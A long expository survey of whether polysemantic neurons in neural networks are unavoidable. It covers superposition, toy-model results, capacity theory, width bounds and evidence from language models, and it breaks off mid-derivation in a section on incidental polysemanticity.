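# Is polysemanticity in neural networks unavoidable, or avoidable at a cost?

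## Polysemantic neurons, superposition and what "unavoidable" can mean

Polysemanticity is the tendency of single neurons in an artificial neural network to respond to several unrelated things. It matters most to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what trained networks compute by looking inside them. If every neuron stood for one thing, they could list what a network represents by going through its neurons. But many neurons stand for several, and researchers disagree about whether a network could perform well if each neuron stood for only one.

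One much-discussed polysemantic neuron is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes this neuron using pictures generated to raise its output. The method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the output. A penalty for similarity makes the pictures differ from one another. For unit 55, they showed cats, foxes and cars.

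In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) rejected the idea that the neuron tracks some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the pictures show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars, with nothing to connect them. They also explained that such neurons are a nuisance because, if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

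Language models have such neurons too. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) shows one in GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "lame", and to some prepositions. Researchers usually find these neurons by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most and noticing that they fall into unrelated groups. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) has a stricter test. It requires that the neuron respond strongly to two distinct concepts and that changing its output alter the network's behaviour with respect to both.

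### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron is one unit of a network's layer. It takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The usual choice in this literature is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer of $m$ neurons (a layer of width $m$) produces $m$ activations, which are the coordinates of a point in an $m$-dimensional space called the activation space. Each neuron is one axis of this space. A direction is any fixed combination of neurons, and an axis is a direction that contains a single neuron.

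A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a dog" or "is in French". Most of the work on polysemanticity assumes that each feature has its own direction. If feature $i$ is present with strength $f_i$ and has direction $w_i$, the layer's activations are the sum

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

over all $d$ features. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues judge it well supported for some concepts and false for others, so it is best to treat it as an approximation. Black and colleagues give one reason for care. They multiplied the activations of an InceptionV1 layer by a constant, which leaves the direction unchanged, and the network went from classifying a cougar as a cougar to classifying it as a cheetah.

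There is no settled definition of "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three. The first counts any function of the input, which is too broad to be useful because it makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network discovers before we do. The third, which they tentatively adopt, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also assumes part of the answer to whether polysemanticity is avoidable, because it implies that a network with enough neurons would give each feature its own.

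### Where the axes mean something

A nonlinearity such as ReLU can distinguish a neuron's axis from other directions because it acts on each neuron separately. In a layer of two neurons, ReLU sends the point (1, −1) to (1, 0). But if we first rotate the plane by 45 degrees, the point lands on (√2, 0), ReLU leaves it there, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the layer can therefore change what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues call these neuron axes a privileged basis, and they expect some incentive for features to align with them during training.

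Other parts of a network have no such operation, including word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word, and a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. One can apply any invertible transformation to these vectors, apply its inverse to the weights that multiply them, and get a network with the same behaviour but completely different axes. There is therefore no reason to expect an axis in such a space to have a single meaning, and Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for privileged axes.

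It is less clear how strongly features align with the privileged axes in practice. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often look interpretable, though less often than neurons do, and cites two earlier studies that disagreed on whether there was any difference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. Coherent top examples are therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents only one thing. We also can't learn much about why a neuron is polysemantic from seeing that its top examples are mixed.

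### Superposition

Olah and colleagues proposed an explanation, which they called superposition, based on another observation in InceptionV1. Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no pure car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The clean car detector one layer earlier shows that the network could detect cars separately from dogs. Spreading the car feature over dog neurons saves neurons, and later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear in the same place.

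A hypothetical case from Black and colleagues shows how a network can tell apart features that share a neuron. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron with a threshold that only A and B together can pass will fire for car wheels but for nothing else on either list.

The term has since acquired an exact definition, which Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) give in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* and Shi and colleagues adopt. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

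1. The directions overlap. For every feature in the set there is another whose direction is not at right angles to its own, so that $\langle w_i, w_j \rangle \neq 0$.
2. The values are recoverable. A single decoder, meaning a function from the activations back to the feature values, explains at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the variance of every feature in the set, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance fixed in advance.

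When the directions of two features overlap, a reading along one direction picks up some of the other feature when that feature is active. This error is called interference, and the second condition requires it to stay small.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The first feature has direction +1 and the second −1, so the activation is $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is present (value 1) independently with probability $p$. The decoder takes the positive part of $h$ as the first feature and the negative part as the second. It errs only when both features are present, because they cancel and $h$ is zero, as it is when neither is present. The decoder explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when $p = 0.01$ and zero when $p = 0.5$. A linear decoder never explains more than 50%, however rare the features are. Whether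 two features count as in superposition therefore depends on how often they occur and which decoders are allowed.

Interference can also help. When Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words in a text, "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas" because the two words tend to occur together.

### Mixed neurons with and without superposition

It is easy to run polysemanticity and superposition together, and a small calculation shows why one should not. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, cat faces with strength $f_1$ and car fronts with strength $f_2$. Put the first feature on the first axis and the second on the second. Each neuron then has one meaning. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees. The neurons' activations become

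$$n_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and both neurons respond to cats and to cars. By any test that looks at neurons they are polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, so the first condition fails and there is no superposition. Nothing has gone missing: $(n_1 + n_2)/\sqrt{2}$ returns the cat feature exactly, and $(n_2 - n_1)/\sqrt{2}$ the car feature. Someone who knew the angle could undo the mixing without a second network or any loss of accuracy.

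A layer with ReLU allows the turn less freely, because $n_1$ would have to go negative whenever a car appears alone. A large enough positive bias avoids this by keeping both neurons above zero, where ReLU leaves their values unchanged. Elhage and colleagues saw some of their small networks learn to do this during training.

If there are more features than neurons and every feature excites at least one neuron, some neuron must respond to more than one feature. No rotation can prevent this, because a space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. For example, five features spaced evenly in a plane are 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions have an inner product of about 0.31, and the other pairs have about −0.81. However this pentagon is rotated, at least one of the two neurons responds to several of the five features.

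However, the premise concerns only the features that a network represents, and the world may contain any number that the network ignores. A layer of a thousand neurons could devote each neuron to one feature and drop the rest, though it would lose some accuracy. Sharing neurons among features is attractive because few features are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the typical case as one with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

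### Asking the question of features instead of neurons

The literature usually calls neurons polysemantic, so the usual question is whether each neuron in a network can have just one meaning. Some writers ask it about other objects, and the answer may change. The glossary in *Zoom In* counts any scalar function of the input as a feature, so it can use the term "polysemantic features" and contrast them with pure ones. If a feature is defined as a single property, that term is a contradiction, but one can still ask whether the activation along the feature's direction responds only to that property. Black and colleagues observe that when features outnumber neurons, some directions must overlap, so the activation along each of them picks up traces of other features. This is a milder failure than that of the cat-and-car neuron, because a threshold can often remove the traces.

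We can also ask whether polysemanticity is avoidable in the directions that a researcher extracts from a trained network. This is commonly done with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. An entry in that list, called a latent, can also mix meanings. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) traces mixed latents to features that often occur together, given a limit on how much information the autoencoder may use to describe each input. A mixed latent may therefore result from the extraction rather than the network. Every neuron in a layer could also be polysemantic even though each feature has its own direction that a good enough method would find.

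### Four readings of "unavoidable"

The word "unavoidable" covers at least four claims in this debate. They differ in what it would take to make the sharing go away.

In the simplest sense, polysemanticity is unavoidable when a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Elhage and colleagues write that a network may embed more features than it has neurons, and that "Polysemanticity is inevitable if this happens". That conditional claim is hardly open to dispute. The dispute is over whether real networks meet the condition, which could be avoided by adding neurons or representing fewer features.

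A stronger claim is that sharing neurons is optimal. This means that, for a fixed number of neurons, a network without sharing is possible, but the arrangement with the lowest loss (the error that training reduces) shares them. A calculation in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) supports this for features that are equally important, independent and rarely active. Representing a few more of them than the width allows without sharing lowers the loss much more than the added interference raises it, so the arrangement without superposition is never the best one. The result can differ for other features. Shi and colleagues report an earlier model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) in which sharing helps only when the features' values have heavier tails than a normal distribution, as those of rare features tend to.

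Polysemanticity can also arise from the way a network is trained. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. Some neurons still came to represent several features. The random starting weights can push several features towards one neuron, and regularisation or noise during training can keep them there. People who stress this mechanism regard much polysemanticity as an accident, because they think ordinary training misses an equally good network whose neurons have separate meanings. On this view, adding neurons would not guarantee separate meanings, but a different training procedure might.

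The last claim is that a neuron may look mixed to us because we have no word for the one property it tracks. *Feature Visualization* describes a modest example, in which a neuron that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads also fired for a spoon. The neuron was responding to a texture that the fur and the spoon shared. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found something similar across language models of very different sizes. A neuron that fires for "bank" in texts about lenders and about riversides may seem to compress two concepts when it responds to the word itself. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no natural human description, and cite Hewitt and colleagues (2025) for the view that human vocabulary may not cover what networks represent. If that is common, no amount of width or retraining will make every neuron look simple to us. This probably does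 not explain the cat-and-car neuron, given what Olah and colleagues saw in its pictures.

### Practical cost

Some researchers accept that sharing neurons between meanings makes the best use of a fixed number of neurons, but deny that the number has to stay fixed. Barez and colleagues hold that superposition results from architectures that permit it, rather than being inherent in deep networks, and that designers could forbid it. The argument is then about how many more neurons or parameters, or how much more computation, a network without sharing needs to match an ordinary network's performance, or how much higher its loss is if its size stays fixed.

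A network's neuron count and the amount of computation it performs need not grow together. Elhage and colleagues suppose that a network with $n$ shared neurons performs about as well as one with $kn$ single-meaning neurons, for some $k$ that may be large. But they argue that the real constraint is computation, and most neurons are inactive most of the time. A neuron for German, for example, need not run on French text. In a network that computed only the neurons that fire, one could split each shared neuron into dedicated ones without adding computation. They call this limiting case too optimistic, and such a network would still have to store the weights of all $kn$ neurons. Still, the case shows that the claim that separate meanings require more resources is incomplete until one names the resource.

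How much each source of mixing contributes in a real network is an open question. Shi and colleagues found no measurement of this for any trained model, and Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

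## The view that networks must share neurons because features outnumber them

Many researchers think polysemanticity is unavoidable because the world has far more properties worth knowing about than any layer has neurons. A network that reserved a neuron for each property it represented would have to ignore most of them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* concludes that when features greatly outnumber neurons, the neurons are "forced to be polysemantic".

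Language is probably the best case for this view. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many pairs of tokens, such as "social security", mean something that neither token means alone. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Most of these never occur, but the pairs that do occur compete for neurons with longer phrases, names, topics and grammatical roles. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest has only about 524,000 neurons across all its layers.

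The argument also relies on features being rare. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, most text does not mention Martin Luther King, so a neuron reserved for him would almost always be inactive. If the feature for him shares neurons with other rare features, errors arise mainly when several of them occur together, which seldom happens. Many features can also share neurons because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that a trained network noisily simulates a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

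If this is right, a network that doesn't share neurons among features would perform worse than one of the same size that does. Gurnee and colleagues draw this conclusion, and they expect attempts to remove superposition either to hide it or to produce uncompetitive models.

### A network trained to compress rare features

Nobody knows in advance which features a real network represents, so Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on small networks with invented data. Each input is a list $f$ of $d$ feature values. A value is zero with probability $S$, and otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $d$, and then restore it:

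$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction $w_i$ of feature $i$. The network uses the same directions to write the features and to read them back, and $b$ is a list of biases. Training minimises the squared error, summed over inputs and weighted by how much each feature matters:

$$L = \sum_f \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2$$

The importance $I_i$ stands in for the fact that some features help a real network's predictions much more than others.

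When the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, it kept more of the features the rarer they were. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The same network without the final ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions, however rare they were.

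Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the loss into two parts. For the network without ReLU, it behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_j\cdot w_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second measures interference and rises whenever two directions overlap. Adding ReLU changes the second sum. If only feature $i$ is present, with value 1, the false reading on feature $j$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot w_i + b_j)$, which is zero whenever the overlap is negative. Opposed directions therefore cause no interference unless both features are present. A negative bias can also remove the false readings caused by small positive overlaps, though it weakens the true readings.

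The hidden layer of this model has no ReLU of its own, so its axes have no special status. The experiment demonstrates superposition of directions. The further claim that neurons must therefore be polysemantic rests on features outnumbering neurons. Elhage and colleagues also call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

### When sharing pays: two features in one dimension

In the two-feature example from the previous section, the features point in opposite directions along one dimension. Each is present (value 1) independently with probability $p$, and a ReLU decoder makes errors only when both are present. Is this better than keeping one feature and dropping the other?

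If the network drops the second feature and always outputs zero for it, the output is wrong by 1 on a share $p$ of inputs, so the expected squared error is $p$. The opposed code is wrong by 1 on both features on a share $p^2$ of inputs, so its expected squared error is $2p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, dropping the feature gives an error of 0.01, fifty times the 0.0002 from sharing. The two errors are equal at $p = 1/2$.

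Zero is a poor guess for a common feature, however. A network that dropped the second feature could answer with its average value, $p$, which lowers the error to $p(1-p)$. The error for a rare feature barely changes (from 0.01 to 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$), but the break-even point between sharing and dropping moves from 1/2 to 1/3. The opposed code can be improved in the same way. Its activation is zero when both features are present or neither is, and a decoder with a bias can then answer with the probability that both are. Sharing then beats dropping for every $p$ below 1/2 again. Better guesses therefore change the break-even point, but sharing keeps its advantage for rare features.

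Whether sharing a neuron gives the lowest loss also depends on the features' relative importance. Suppose errors on the second feature are weighted $I$ times as heavily as errors on the first, and the decoders again output zero. The loss is $Ip$ for dropping the second feature, $p$ for dropping the first, and $(1+I)p^2$ for the opposed code. Sharing gives the lowest loss when $p$ is below both $I/(1+I)$ and $1/(1+I)$. This threshold is 1/2 for equally important features and about 0.09 if one feature is ten times as important as the other.

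This is a simplified version of the phase diagram that Elhage and colleagues drew for their networks. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the share of inputs on which the features are present, from 100% down to 1%. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The diagram has three regions, in which the second feature is dropped, shares the dimension, or takes it over. The boundaries are sharp because the arrangement with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two arrangements' losses cross. They found a similar diagram for three features in two dimensions.

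Shi and colleagues point to a comment, published with the original report, that describes a case missing from the diagram. In the comment, Tom McGrath calculates the expected loss exactly for the two-feature network without biases. When both features are important and often present, the best network may give them the *same* direction, at about 0.7 of full length. It then stores something like their sum and can't recover each one separately.

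### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions in a plane can be 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only one feature is present, with strength $t > 0$, the readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, which leaves exactly the right value for all three features.

With two features present at strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The decoder identifies the right features but halves their strengths. If the strengths are 1 and 0.4, the readings for these features are 0.8 and −0.1, so the decoder misses the weaker one. When all three are present at the same strength, the directions add up to zero. The activations are then identical to those for an input with no features, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

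*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates the failure with colours. The three directions stand for red, green and blue. A dark red with components (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with components (1, 2/3, 2/3) map to the same point of the plane. If no colour may contain more than two of the three components, each point stands for only one colour, but salmon and white, which contain all three, cannot be represented. So this code works only if the three features never occur together.

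### How much overlap is unavoidable

These small arrangements are as good as geometry allows. For any $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, with $d$ greater than $m$, the squared overlaps satisfy

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

where the sum counts each pair twice. Shi and colleagues outline the proof. The table of all inner products has $d$ ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, which gives $d^2/m$. This is also the sum of all squared entries in the table, and subtracting the diagonal leaves the bound.

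The bound is 7.5 for five features in two dimensions. The pentagon meets it exactly, so no other arrangement of five full-length directions has less total overlap.

The same bound is much less of a problem in wide layers. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the total squared overlap must be at least 90,000, but this is spread over almost 100 million ordered pairs. The average can therefore be as low as 0.0009, which corresponds to an inner product of about 0.03, or an angle of roughly 88 degrees. The amount of interference depends on how many of these small overlaps act at once.

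The bound also helps to explain why the network without ReLU gained nothing from superposition. Shi and colleagues show that if features are uncorrelated and all have variance $\sigma^2$, no linear readout can bring the total squared error below $(d-m)\sigma^2$. Dropping $d-m$ features and guessing their averages gives exactly that error. For the pentagon, reading each feature along its own direction gives an error of $7.5\sigma^2$, and the best linear readout gives $3\sigma^2$, the same as dropping three of the five features. So in this setting, any gain from packing in extra features has to come from a nonlinear step that corrects the readings.

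### Which features get a dimension of their own

Real features differ in importance and rarity, and the network has to divide its dimensions among them. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis and colleagues treat this as the division of a budget. Shi and colleagues give their definition of a feature's capacity as

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2}$$

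where the sum includes the feature itself. Capacity is 1 when no other direction overlaps with the feature's, and it falls as overlap grows. The capacities of all features add up to at most $m$, so they behave like fractions of a dimension. A feature in an opposed pair has 1/2, in the triangle 2/3, and in the pentagon 2/5. Elhage and colleagues had arrived at the same quantity under another name, and in their networks features clustered at just such fractions.

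Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best division for a network with a quadratic activation in place of ReLU and with independent features. It depends on each feature's importance $v_i$, on a price $\lambda$ that rises when dimensions are scarce, and on the kurtosis $k$ of the feature's values. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the values divided by the square of their average second power, for values centred on zero. It is 3 for a normal distribution and large for a quantity that is usually zero. For $k$ above 3, the outcome for feature $i$ is:

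- the network drops it if $v_i$ is below $2\lambda/(k-1)$;
- it gets a full dimension if $v_i$ is above $\lambda$;
- it shares dimensions if $v_i$ lies in between.

If $k$ is 3 or less, no features share dimensions, and the $m$ most important features take all of them. A feature that equals +1 or −1 on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and zero otherwise, has kurtosis $k = 1/p$. At $p = 0.01$, features share dimensions if their importance is between about a fiftieth of $\lambda$ and $\lambda$. If features are present on a third of inputs or more, none share dimensions.

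The theory behind this view predicts that a network gives the most important features their own dimensions, represents many rarer ones in shared dimensions, and does not represent the rest. So even this theory does not predict that every neuron is mixed.

The shapes may be less general. In *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues prove that, in the toy models, features that use up all the available capacity settle into separate subspaces and spread as evenly as possible within each. Shi and colleagues note that the quadratic model tends to form one large block of overlapping features, while the ReLU model forms small polygons.

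### How wide a layer must be to read its features

For a stored feature to be useful right away, a neuron in the next layer should be able to recover its value with a weighted sum. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be for this. They required one fixed linear readout to recover each of $d$ features to within an error $\varepsilon$ on every input with at most $k$ features present. At fixed $\varepsilon$, a width of order $k^2\log d$ is enough, and a width of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$ is necessary.

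The upper bound comes from a simple construction. If every overlap is smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, $k$ active features together disturb a reading by less than $\varepsilon$. Directions with random entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt m$ achieve this with high probability once $m$ is large enough. The lower bound is harder to prove because a feature can be read along a different direction from the one it is written along. The overlap between one feature's reading direction and the other features' writing directions must be small. Garg and colleagues show that, in a layer that is too narrow, some feature has at least $2k$ others that each disturb its reading by more than $\varepsilon/k$. At least $k$ of these shift the reading with the same sign, so an input that contains those $k$ shifts it by more than the allowed $\varepsilon$.

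The number of features, $d$, appears only inside a logarithm, so it can grow exponentially with width, which favors the view. But the required width grows much faster with the number of features present at once. For a million features and an error below 1/2, which is enough to tell 0 from 1, the proof gives about 23,000 neurons if ten features may be present together. If a hundred may be present, it gives more than two million, when one million would be enough to give each feature its own neuron.

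Some other decoders need much less width. Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width of order $k\log(d/k)$ is enough if the decoder can search for the sparsest set of features that explains the activations. But that search is an optimisation problem, which a single neuron can't solve in one step. Garg and colleagues also found that adding a bias and an activation function to the linear readout does not help much in the worst case.

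A network trained to do well on average may need less width than one that must handle every possible input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* studies features that are either present or absent, read with a ReLU and a bias. If features occur at random, the readout can, with high probability, identify exactly which ones are present when there are up to about $m/\log d$ of them. If it has to work for every possible combination, the limit is only about $\sqrt m$, even when the feature directions are very evenly spread. The near-quadratic width comes from this stricter requirement.

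*Emergent phases of superposition* reports results from training the toy model at a larger size, with 10,000 identical features, of which 50 are present on average. At every width tested, the network represented more features than it had dimensions. Networks represented all the features only above a critical width, and narrower ones dropped some entirely. For rare features, the critical width grows like $k\log(d/k)$, where $k$ is now the average number of features present. This matches the compressed-sensing formula rather than the near-quadratic one.

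All of these results concern storing features and reading them back. Computing new features with shared neurons has tighter limits.

### Shared neurons in language models

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether any of this happens in real models by using probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a labelled property from a network's activations. They limited each probe to a few neurons, sometimes just one, to find where a property is encoded. They probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

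Their best evidence for superposition comes from 21 compound words such as "prime factors". They looked for neurons that respond to the compound but not to either word without the other, and found many that did this almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and the fragment "International Coven". In a large collection of text, 16 of the 20 examples that activate it most strongly are German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at those top examples would have thought the neuron had one meaning.

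The model can still tell the phrases apart by combining neurons. Three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security". Each also responds to other things, sometimes more strongly, but those other things mostly differ between the three. Adding up their activations therefore separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. Two-word phrases suit this method very well because two of them can never end at the same word.

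The weights also provide indirect evidence. A neuron that responds to many rare features should have large input weights and a strongly negative bias, which suppresses interference. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seem to have one meaning, such as French text or code in the Go programming language. When they set the French neuron of the smallest model to zero, the model's loss on French text rose by 8%, and other text was almost unaffected. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Dedicated neurons for broad, important features fit the capacity account well, though the researchers stress that they can't rule out rare additional meanings.

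If a probe finds that three neurons together predict a property and none does so alone, the cause may be superposition, but the property may instead be a combination of simpler ones, each with its own neuron. A model might recognise a living female soccer player with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. The "social security" neurons are harder to explain this way, because each responds to unrelated phrases. The models also all come from one family trained on the same data, and even the largest was far from the frontier in 2023. The study shows that language models do share neurons among rare features, at least in early layers, but it doesn't establish how many features they represent.

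### Loss and width in language models

If superposition limits performance, the effect of widening a model should follow a predictable curve. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derived such a curve in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a version of the toy model in which some features are more frequent than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights. When they reversed the rule so that it pushed every direction towards length 1, the network represented nearly all features.

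When the network represents only the most frequent features, its loss comes from the features it leaves out, and how the loss falls with width depends on how quickly feature frequency drops off. When it represents all the features, the loss comes from overlaps between their directions. Well-spread directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of about $1/m$, so the loss should fall as $1/m$. It did in simulations, unless a few features were much more frequent than the rest. Among networks of equal width, those with more superposition had lower loss.

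Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to $1/m^\alpha$, where $m$ is the model's width, and found $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, against a prediction of 1. Published results for the Chinchilla models implied $0.88 \pm 0.06$. If the models represented only their most frequent features, the exponent in the toy model would be near zero, because token frequencies fall off roughly in inverse proportion to rank. The fit clearly favours strong superposition over that alternative.

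Liu and colleagues' work is weaker as evidence about neurons. To compare real models with the toy model, they treated each token in the vocabulary as one feature. They examined only the output layer, which compares the model's final vector with one direction per token. The vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and the vector has at most a few thousand dimensions, so these directions must overlap, whatever happens elsewhere in the network. The final vector also belongs to the residual stream, whose axes have no special status, so superposition there does not make any neuron polysemantic.

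A loss that falls as $1/m$ could also have other causes. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier model in which many parameters serve the same function with independent noise, and averaging that noise produces the same curve. They think this model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. Wider language models are also usually deeper, so the fit doesn't isolate the effect of width. To explain the exponent, Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output layer but don't identify what drives the loss in the whole network.

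### Do a trained network's features outnumber its neurons?

The counting argument is that a network must share neurons if it represents more features than it has neurons. The toy model meets this condition because the experimenters chose the number of features. For a real network, the condition has to be checked, and none of the studies above does so. Gurnee and colleagues tested for about a hundred properties, far fewer than there are neurons. Liu and colleagues could count the features in the output layer only because they defined the features as tokens.

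*Emergent phases of superposition* points out that researchers have extracted millions of directions from language models. That is far more than the width of any layer, which suggests that features outnumber neurons. But the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder is not a count of the network's features, because the people who train the autoencoder choose that number, and one feature can be split among several latents.

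The number of features also depends on what counts as one feature. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions to save space from features that share them because they are related. A network may place the days of the week around a circle because their order matters. One could count the days as seven overlapping features or as a single two-dimensional feature that overlaps with nothing.

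The number of features may be a fact about the network under some conditions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers activations that are exact sums of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list, and assumes that the data contain every combination of features. Any other list that efficiently trades off its length against the number of entries it needs per input must then sometimes use at least $2K$ entries for a single input. One could therefore tell the original list apart from the others and count its entries. But real text almost certainly does not contain every combination of features, so such a count would need evidence that the result still holds when this assumption fails.

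Defenders of the view can reply that an exact count is unnecessary, because a wider layer will represent more features. Gurnee and colleagues saw signs of this, and suggest that where a small model has one neuron for text in capital letters, a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting in online posts.

The capacity account makes the reply more precise. Suppose importance falls off as a power of rank, $v_i \propto i^{-a}$, and all features have the same kurtosis $k$. The thresholds above imply that the network represents $((k-1)/2)^{1/a}$ times as many features as it gives full dimensions to. For $k = 100$, this ratio is about 50 if $a = 1$ and about 7 if $a = 2$. The ratio does not depend on the layer's width, so widening the layer gives more features a dimension of their own but also brings in new features that share dimensions.

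This holds only if useful features never run out. If they do, or if importance drops sharply after some rank, a wide enough layer could give every feature that matters its own dimension with little loss. The argument that networks must share neurons therefore depends on how many rare features there are and how useful they are, both of which are assumed rather than measured in the toy models.

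## The view that much sharing is an accident of training

Chance can make neurons polysemantic even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). Before training begins, one neuron may happen to respond slightly more than any other to both dogs and aeroplanes. Training strengthens useful responses that already exist, so this neuron can end up representing both features while another neuron represents nothing. This explanation is compatible with the view that some sharing is unavoidable.

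### From random weights to a shared neuron

An earlier report by several of the same researchers, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the mechanism in a small network much like the one Elhage and colleagues used. It has $d$ features and at least as many neurons, so $m \ge d$. Each input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. Feature $i$ sets the neurons' activations to its direction $w_i$, and the network reads feature $j$ back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i)$. The loss is

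$$L = \sum_i \Big[(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 + \lambda \lVert w_i\rVert_1\Big]$$

The first term is smallest when each direction has length 1, and the second measures interference. The third, an L1 penalty on activations, is the sum of their absolute values multiplied by a small constant $\lambda$.

Many arrangements reach the lowest possible loss. Each feature can have its own neuron, or two features can share a neuron with opposite signs, as in the earlier two-feature example. Sharing causes no interference because no input contains both features. A neuron can therefore represent zero, one or two features, and the loss is the same in each case.

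The starting weights decide which of these arrangements the network reaches. Two forces act on each weight $w_{ik}$, which connects feature $i$ to neuron $k$. The first term of the loss makes the weight grow in proportion to its size, and the penalty shrinks it at a constant rate. If we ignore interference for now, a weight grows only if its absolute value is above

$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2}$$

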